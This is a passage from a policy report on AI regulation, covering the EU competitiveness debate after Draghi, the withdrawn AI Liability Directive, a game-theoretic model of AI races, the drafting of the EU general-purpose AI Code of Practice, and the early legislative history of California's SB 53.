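The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, soon drew a stronger conclusion from the report. Its *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) argued that the best option was to rescind the AI Act and start again with narrower rules. The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024) objected to competitiveness as a goal, calling it a "narrow and poorly defined" motive, and argued that AI policy should serve the public and challenge the power of large technology companies.

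The Commission accepted the goal, and in January 2025 it presented its Competitiveness Compass, a plan for its five-year term that builds on Draghi's analysis. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025) describes a "growth and investment Commission" with competitiveness "front and centre" of its mandate. According to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, a web page about the report, von der Leyen also included many of Draghi's recommendations in her instructions to each commissioner.

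Much of what Draghi asked for needed money or the agreement of national governments. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, noted in October 2024 that the EU's budget for shared supercomputers remained at €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. More than a year after the report, progress on its recommendations had been slow, according to CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), and governments had turned to reducing Europe's dependence on American technology. The Commission could withdraw one of its own proposals much faster, and did so within weeks of presenting the Compass.

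### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems sue for damages. They usually have to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a system only the company can examine. The directive would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

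In July 2024 the Commission sent the Parliament and the member states an updated text of the proposed AI liability directive, which matched the finished AI Act and gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI systems, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its work programme for the year. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called this a surprise move and counted 37 withdrawals in total.

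The Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal, and it left open whether it would try again in another form. Two other explanations circulated. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* noted that the technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, linked the decision to the AI summit in Paris, where US Vice-President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation. They reported that the Commission added the directive to the list in the final version of its programme.

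Vance gave that speech on the day the Commission adopted the programme, so the speech alone is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that American opposition in general might have contributed, but the proposal's prospects had looked poor even before the summit. The competitiveness programme made it easier to drop a stalled proposal and may have tipped the decision, but the public record does not show that it did more.

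Axel Voss, the German conservative leading the Parliament's work on the directive, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). He had started on the file only that month. In 2024 he had worried that the directive would overlap with the EU's updated product liability rules, but saw enough gaps in them to continue. The law firm Reed Smith argued in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* that those rules, which now cover software, should be enough alongside ordinary civil liability. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that some in the industry welcomed a tidier set of rules.

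The withdrawal left the EU with a weaker approach to liability than the 2022 proposal would have created, but it did not change existing law, because the directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI prove their claims, had never been enacted. As with the veto of SB 1047, lawmakers gave up tools that would have made developers answer for harm in court.

### The argument in five premises

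Draghi, ITIF and the opponents of SB 1047 used versions of the same argument. To justify easing the rules on frontier developers, it needs five premises:

1. The rules cost frontier developers a material amount.
2. The cost slows development or moves it elsewhere.
3. Rivals in other jurisdictions do not bear the same cost.
4. Falling behind those rivals would be worse than the loss of safety from easing the rules.
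5. Easing the rules would close the gap.

A legislator who rejects any one of these has a reason to keep the rules, though perhaps in a simpler form.

### What compliance costs

Draghi offers no estimate of what the AI Act costs a frontier developer. The closest figure in *The future of European competitiveness* is for the GDPR, which he says can cost a large organisation up to €10 million. That figure rests on a survey in which 68 per cent of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million on complying. Draghi also expects the cost of training a frontier model to reach $1 billion soon and $10 billion by the end of the decade.

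If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, €10 million is 1 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. The AI Act requires different work from the GDPR, including tests for dangerous abilities, so complying with it may cost more. The table therefore adds a hypothetical case in which compliance costs ten times as much.

| Cost of compliance | $100 million run | $1 billion run | $10 billion run |
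|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (highest GDPR estimate) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $100 million (invented) | 100% | 10% | 1% |

The percentages overstate the burden in one respect, because a developer also pays for staff, failed experiments and the computing power that serves its customers. Paperwork and testing are therefore probably a minor expense for the largest developers. But the burden could be serious for a company that spends $100 million on a model. Europe's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it is more likely to cover such companies.

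A more recent case against the Act puts more weight on fines. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an ITIF post, Nagrath (2026) points out that the maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide revenue from all its businesses. Microsoft took in $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. The Act's highest fine, 7 per cent of all revenue, would be $19.7 billion, which is more than the projected AI revenue.

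But the 7 per cent ceiling applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring. For general-purpose models, Article 101 of the Act sets the ceiling at 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3 per cent would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of its projected AI revenue. Nagrath is right that a diversified company risks a fine out of proportion to its AI business. But only a company that breaks the rules would pay the fine, so its size is weak evidence of the cost of complying.

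### Does the cost slow development or move it?

ITIF's 2024 article gives two examples of harm to Europe. Scale AI, an American company that supplies data for training models, chose London over the EU for its headquarters, and Meta declined to release its latest model in the EU, citing regulatory concerns. Meta's decision deprived European customers of a product but did not slow the model's development. Scale AI's decision did move investment, but a developer that moved to London would still have to comply with the AI Act for any model it sold in the EU.

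Draghi reports that 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups that became worth more than $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 later moved their headquarters abroad. Most went to the United States, which had more capital and a larger unified market. That period ended before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the Act cannot explain those founders' decisions.

There is better evidence that the GDPR has changed what companies do. Draghi cites research that found that EU companies stored 26 per cent less data and processed 15 per cent less than comparable American ones. He has since said that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for EU companies. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) replies that the law is meant to reduce data use, since it requires companies to collect only the data they need. A fall in data use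 is therefore partly a sign that the law works. Companies still bear the cost, but legislators can't remove all of it without also removing the data protection.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. The evidence comes mostly from industries other than AI. A British regulatory sandbox for financial companies cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and companies that completed testing there received 6.6 times as much investment as others. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and charged companies fees to pay for it. Abiri also credits California's zero-emission vehicle rule, which the state weakened in 1996, with helping to create Tesla.

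Some of this evidence is weak. Companies that complete a sandbox were probably more promising from the start. Sandboxes also make an existing rule easier to satisfy, so their results cannot show that the rule itself helps. The drug figures do show that a well-funded regulator works faster, which is relevant to AI offices with small staffs. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

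Anu Bradford, who developed the theory of the Brussels effect, takes a middle position in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). According to Abiri's summary, she argues that digital rules impose real costs, especially on smaller companies, but that Europe's technology gap comes much more from shallow and divided capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. These causes are close to Draghi's list of barriers, although he blames regulation more than Bradford does.

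The clearest case of an AI rule causing delay comes from China, where the technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment, according to a study that Abiri cites. But neither SB 1047 nor the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models required developers to wait for official permission, so the case gives opponents of those rules little support.

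### Do rivals escape the rules?

The AI Act's duties depend on where a model is sold, so a French developer and a Californian one have the same duties when they serve a German customer. The Act therefore gives American developers no legal advantage over European ones within the European market.

Nagrath is concerned with a different rivalry, between the United States and China. American chatbots account for more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones for 0.03 per cent, so American developers bear most of the Act's cost. Meanwhile, Chinese companies can spend their money on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia.

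But the same figures undermine any threat to leave, because companies that together hold 95 per cent of a market have a great deal to lose by abandoning it. Nagrath's argument gives an American official a reason to oppose the Act, but a European legislator would need some further reason to care which foreign supplier bears the cost.

Abiri notes that Chinese developers have also faced binding rules on generative AI at home since 2023, including security assessments and compulsory filings with the regulator. These rules are partly about political censorship, so they differ from the AI Act's duties. China also dropped a proposed requirement to license every service in advance. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. Chinese rivals thus quite possibly bear a lighter burden on frontier safety.

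### Is falling behind worse?

Draghi believes that falling behind would make Europe poorer and more dependent. He fears that European industry will rely entirely on AI models designed abroad, and that carmakers and robot manufacturers will lose customers to foreign rivals. In the United States, people who want lighter rules more often cite national security and the danger of a Chinese lead.

Abiri criticizes the national-security version of the competitiveness argument, calling it the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that every month gained improves security more than removing any risk through oversight would. Abiri replies that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules substantially slow developers, and being first increases security more than it reduces it.

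On the first condition, Abiri cites Stanford University data showing that in January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 per cent. Abiri says the gap narrowed so quickly because of cheaper training, the open release of many models and the movement of researchers between companies. If a lead lasts only months, a country that gives up safety rules to gain one takes on risks that outlast the benefit.

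Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, and the conclusion that the United States has little to gain by racing China would suit the Chinese government. But the data come from Stanford, and Nagrath, who wants lighter rules, also writes that the gap is narrowing. A stronger objection is that two models can score almost the same on an easy benchmark while one is much better at research or hacking. Even a lead of a few months could matter if the leader used it to build the next generation of models faster. Abiri concedes that whether racing is worthwhile depends on what a temporary advantage would bring.

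This part of the argument is weaker for Europe. The EU has no lead in frontier AI to protect, and it already depends on models built elsewhere. Its rules are one of the few ways it can influence the developers of those models. If it dropped the rules and still failed to catch up, it would be just as dependent and have less influence.

### A model of the race

Whether racing leaves everyone worse off depends on how dangerous it is to skip safety precautions. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this mathematically. In the basic version, two developers compete for a large prize. A developer that takes precautions moves at speed 1. One that skips them moves at a faster speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything.

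If the prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, the safety costs and the chance of being caught matter little. The payoffs below are per unit of time, so finishing sooner is worth more, and they are scaled so that the payoff is 1 when both developers are safe and share the prize.

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

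If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60 per cent risk of disaster, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival gets 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, where the factor of 2 reflects that it takes the whole prize. This is better than the 1 it would get by staying safe. Against an unsafe rival it gets 0.6, which is better than the 0 it would get by staying safe. Both developers therefore cut corners and get 0.6 each, although they would get 1 each if both stayed safe.

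Two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever does best. Safe conduct spreads only if it does better on average than unsafe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires 3*s*(1 − *p*) to be less than 1, so *p* must be greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent.

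| Risk of disaster from cutting corners | What developers do | What would be best for them together | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Stay safe | Stay safe | None needed |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Stay safe | Helps |
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cut corners | Holds back useful progress |

When the prize is far away, earnings along the way matter more, and safe developers usually do well without regulation. Under some conditions they are too cautious, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), uses the same thresholds and also finds no need for regulation outside the middle range.

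Both sides can therefore find support in the model, depending on the risk they assume, and nobody has measured that risk for frontier AI. The model also counts only the developers' gains and losses. Han and colleagues checked that their results hold when a disaster hurts every developer in the race, but a pandemic or an attack on a power grid would mostly hurt other people. Counting their losses would strengthen the case for regulation at lower levels of risk.

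The zero in the table of payoffs represents the outcome feared in the competitiveness argument. If one country makes its own developers act safely while their rivals do not, its developers lose the race and an unsafe rival wins anyway. A rule tied to sales in a large market, such as the AI Act, largely avoids this problem.

### Would easing the rules close the gap?

The timing of Europe's investment gap makes this doubtful. Draghi's venture capital figures are for 2023, a year before the AI Act became law. American AI companies raised more than eight times as much venture capital as European ones, and Draghi's list of barriers includes more obvious reasons for this than the AI Act. Fear of the coming law may still have deterred some investors, as could the GDPR, which had been in force for years. In its 2025 paper Bruegel describes regulation as one possible contributor to Europe's problems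 and "probably not the most important".

Changes to the frontier rules would do little for European companies. According to Nagrath, 12 developers had probably trained models above the EU's threshold. Seven were American and one was European. Easing the duties for those models would mainly benefit foreign companies that can already afford to comply. Draghi was more worried about small companies, which struggle with the GDPR and with differing national rules. Simplifying those rules could help them without changing the duties on frontier models.

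Britain is a rough comparison because it is outside the AI Act and its government has postponed its own AI law, partly for fear of discouraging investment. Scale AI's choice of London suggests that this has brought some benefit. Yet 43 per cent of founders surveyed by Tech Nation, a network for British start-ups, said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation told Parliament that companies and capital were leaving for the United States, and pointed to shortages of AI talent and of money for growing companies. Draghi had found much the same shortages in the EU.

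## 2025: the EU writes its code of practice for general-purpose models

When the AI Act became law in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models were a few lines long. The EU left the detail to a code of practice, which experts wrote between October 2024 and July 2025, while the Commission was building its programme around Draghi's report. The code would largely determine how demanding the duties were in practice, so companies, governments and campaigners lobbied over each draft.

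### What the Act requires

The Act calls developers "providers". Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes in full:

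- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

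A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

A developer could read all this and still not know which tests to run. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) noted that regulators would be just as unsure whether a developer had done enough. The code gives both of them guidance. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing makes a developer's position more predictable, although following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

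### How the final code works

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn the four duties into ten commitments. For a developer preparing to release a new model, the main steps are these:

1. It writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each major risk, the framework defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would need.
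2. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose and writes scenarios of how each might happen.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
4. It compares the results with its tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.
5. It sends the AI Office a report by the time of release, explaining why it judged the risks acceptable and including its test results.
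6. It monitors the model after release, reports serious incidents and normally updates the report every six months if the model is among its most capable.

A developer's highest tier for biological weapons might cover models that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. If its new model scores just below that tier, the developer may still need to install the tier's safeguards, because the safety margin has to allow for the possibility that testers missed some of what the model can do and that users will later find ways around its safeguards.

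The fourth step resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Like the bill, the code requires no official approval before release. But SB 1047 left the final judgement to the courts, while under the code the developer defines acceptable risk itself and has to justify that definition to the AI Office.

### From the first draft to the final text

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. One of the experts was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly supported SB 1047. The drafts appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of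 Practice* (2025). The final version was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale discrimination | Discrimination moved to an optional list | Four, without discrimination |
| Outside assessment before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is as safe as an earlier one, or the developer can find no qualified evaluator |
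| Publication | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Framework, and model reports or similar documents, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay", with details left to separate measures | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### The list of risks

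The first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft included automated AI research in the risk of losing human oversight instead of listing it separately, and the final code also treats it as a way in which people could lose control.

The final code defines manipulation more narrowly than the first draft, which included misinformation and loss of trust in the media. The final version covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

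The biggest loss in the third draft was the coverage of discrimination. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, objected because a recital of the Act (part of its explanatory preamble) names harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy as examples of the risks in question. CDT thought the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by requiring a causal link between a model's advanced capabilities and the risk.

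The drafters had some support in the Act's definition, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination against job applicants arguably falls outside it, because a small, old model can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and a model used by millions of employers could spread one bias much further than a small model could. The text supports either reading, and the drafters chose the one that required less of developers.

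The final code restored a little of what the third draft had removed. When developers list possible risks, they must consider examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material, and then decide which of the listed risks are systemic. They must set measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks, but may use a different test for any others if tiers are unsuitable.

For the catastrophic harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, the list hardly changed. The dilution fell on fundamental rights.

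### Outside assessment

The drafters weakened the rule on outside assessment in the second draft and then restored most of it. In notes explaining their changes in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they wrote that developers had told them that few qualified assessors existed, that compulsory assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted stricter outside testing. The drafters limited compulsory outside assessment to two cases, and a developer could largely judge for itself whether its model fell into either.

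The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored the requirement for outside assessment, except for models that could be "deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that criticised much of the draft, welcomed this change because it made it harder for developers to exempt themselves.

The final code keeps the rule and defines the exemption. A model qualifies if it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks than an earlier model that counts as safe, and if the developer knows of no other reason to think it more dangerous. A developer's most capable model yet could rarely meet that test. The other exemption, for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, is easier to abuse, although they must justify using it in their report to the AI Office.

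Developers must also give outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Except in unusual cases, they also may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The second draft had suggested a 60-day wait.

These evaluators examine the model but do not audit whether the company has kept its commitments, which SB 1047's yearly auditor would have done. The code leaves most of that checking to the AI Office, so its quality depends heavily on the office's staff and budget.

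### Publication and incident reports

The drafters weakened the publication requirement the most, and they recorded their reason. The first draft would have required developers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Developers objected that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The second draft let them instead publish a model card or system card, a shorter document that companies typically already release with a new model.

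The final code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A developer could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full version. Outside researchers would then have less information to check the developer's reasoning, or the AI Office's.

The developers were right about the law, since Article 55 does not require them to publish anything. The first draft of the code went further than the Act, and the final version still goes slightly further.

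Incident reporting went the other way. The first two drafts had repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay", which a company could interpret as it liked. The final code sets deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
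| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years, compared with 12 months in the second draft.

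SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report any safety incident, so the code's deadline is shorter for damage to infrastructure and longer for stolen weights. The code's first draft required developers to report near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The final version mainly asks for data on near misses that seem connected to an actual incident.

### Other changes

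Some other changes also favoured developers. Under the first draft, they would have sent the AI Office their safety reports before deciding to release a model. Companies feared this implied they needed approval, and the second draft moved the deadline to the time of release. The final code allows a further delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office receives an interim report and believes the developer is acting in good faith.

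The final code also does less to protect whistleblowers than the third draft did. The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks. The final code lists non-retaliation as one example of a "healthy risk culture". EU whistleblower law still protects workers, but the code adds little to it.

The drafters dropped numerical performance indicators in the third draft. Many would have shown little, such as a target for the framework to describe procedures for 100 per cent of the relevant commitments. The third draft required security at level SL3 or higher, on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. The final code lets developers set their own security goal, but the goal must include protection against insiders and a hostile group comparable to ten professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

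The first draft of the code would have let a developer release a model that failed its own safety conditions if the developer presented a suitable cost-benefit analysis. The final code has no such exception, so a developer that finds the risks unacceptable must reduce them before releasing the model.

### Pressure from both sides

Developers objected mostly to cost and legal scope. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, said parts of the March draft were inflexible and overly complex and went beyond the Act's requirements. It also argued that such provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without clearly adding value.

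Civil society groups thought the drafters had already conceded too much. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in three of the working groups, warned that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". The Ada Lovelace Institute found the draft's safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft". Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, criticized the cuts to transparency in *EU AI Act* (2025), but also objected to two of the risk categories that the drafters had kept.

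In April 2025, two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Between the March draft and the final text, the drafters reduced the publication requirement to summaries and removed the separate commitment on retaliation. They kept the requirement for outside assessment, which was among those developers had resisted most. Any effect the letter had is hard to separate from that of the companies, which had been asking for similar changes since the first draft.

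On 3 July 2025, a week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The companies included Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral AI, the leading French AI developer. The signatories wanted the pause to cover both the general-purpose rules due in August 2025 and the rules for high-risk uses due a year later. They argued that complicated and overlapping rules would stop Europe from building AI champions and stop its industries from adopting AI fast enough to compete.

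Most of these companies use AI but don't train frontier models, so they had more reason to worry about the high-risk rules than about the code. Mistral was an exception, because the code applied to its own models.

The Commission refused, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period. The Commission published the code on 10 July, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned. Under the Act's original timetable, the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, which gave the companies part of what they had asked for, but it did not postpone the rules for frontier models.

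### Who signed

The first list of signatories had 26 companies, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus one partial signatory. Many are small companies to which the safety chapter has little relevance.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
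| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that he complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta gave up the easier way of demonstrating compliance, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

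Kaplan had a point about uncertainty. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret a single commitment, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. But the Act's wording was even vaguer, so a company that wanted certainty had little to gain by not signing the code.

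xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a clearer indication of which rules developers found burdensome when it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. In a statement reprinted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, the company called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and their copyright provisions "an over-reach". xAI, at least, found the frontier safety duties more acceptable than the EU's other rules.

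### Was the code a dilution?

The final code is weaker than the first draft on discrimination, publication, whistleblowing and the timing of safety reports. It is stricter on incident deadlines and on releasing a model with unacceptable risks, and roughly the same on outside assessment. But the first draft is an imperfect baseline. It was non-binding, and its drafters described it as light in detail and expected to add and remove measures. A fixed deadline that replaced a vague phrase may therefore be added detail rather than a stricter policy.

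Removals from the draft are better evidence of dilution, and most of them reduced what people outside the company and the AI Office could learn. The public lost more than the AI Office did, because the office still receives the full framework and the full report on each model.

The code does not weaken the Act's frontier safety duties. It contains capability tiers, outside evaluators, safety margins and a two-day deadline, none of which Article 55 mentions. The code could not have changed the Act in any case. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's summary, the code is guidance that neither adds to the Act's obligations nor extends them. CDT's objection is the strongest reason to doubt that the code preserves the Act's duties. If discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act, a developer could follow the code, decide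 that the risk is not systemic, and do less than the law requires.

The competitiveness argument explains only some of the changes. In their notes to the second draft, the drafters linked the concessions on outside assessment, publication and the timing of reports to complaints from developers. The complaints were about burden, the limits of the Act and the fear of needing official approval. Burden is the first premise of the competitiveness argument, but the drafters did not mention companies leaving Europe or the EU falling behind. The pause letter openly made that argument, and the Commission rejected it.

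## 2025: what California enacted in SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause a catastrophe, whereas SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they have published. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have made them hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement a month before the signing.

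### The governor's expert group

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published their final report on 17 June 2025.

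In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They argued that the state should build on what developers know about their own models, but also require them to disclose their safety practices and let independent people check their claims. They recommended published safety information, whistleblower protections, third-party assessments and a system for reporting harm after a model's release, but took no position on any bill.

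Newsom had asked for rules grounded in evidence. Bommasani and colleagues counted simulations, forecasts and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. Under that definition, a legislature can cite evidence for rules it passes before a disaster occurs.

The experts put particular weight on outside checks, calling third-party assessment "essential". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from July, reprints passages in which they explain that transparency is insufficient by itself because a company can only disclose what it knows. Outside assessors are more numerous than a company's own testers, come from more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer. The report cites the energy industry as a cautionary example, because its internal studies predicted serious harm years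 before the public understood it.

In the report, Bommasani and colleagues presented competitiveness mostly as something that good rules can support. They wrote that policy could attract talent to California and that transparency could advance competition. They also argued that if outsiders verify what companies publish about safety, companies will compete to do better, in a "race to the top". They accepted that compliance is a burden and advised states to reduce it by harmonising their rules. None of their eight principles concerns companies leaving the state. They expected California's governance to set an example "with worldwide impact", similar to the California effect.

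*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, noted that the experts had mostly endorsed the kinds of policy Newsom had vetoed but had barely discussed legal liability, a large omission.

### From a small bill to a disclosure law

SB 53 began in January 2025 with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May, before the bill required anyone to publish a safety plan.

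Senator Scott Wiener added the disclosure duties on 8 July. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented them as the expert group's recommendations and as a way to make companies' voluntary commitments binding. He gave up on liability at this stage, before the summer's bargaining began. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he stressed on social media that the bill would not make developers liable for harm their models caused.

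On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee tightened the bill. Its staff had pointed out that Wiener's draft omitted independent audits, although SB 1047 had included them and the experts favoured outside checks. They compared the omission to letting students mark their own exams. Wiener agreed to yearly audits starting in 2030, which would give the small auditing industry four years to grow. The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, added a 24-hour deadline for emergencies and set the fines, which Wiener had left blank. It exempted developers with yearly revenue of $100 million or less to spare start-ups. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee acted despite renewed objections from the technology industry.

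The bill then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private which bills may proceed. On 29 August the committee advanced SB 53 without the audits and with a $500 million revenue threshold. The bill changed again on 5 September, so much that the privacy committee had to hold a second hearing, as its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted it 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

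### What a developer must do

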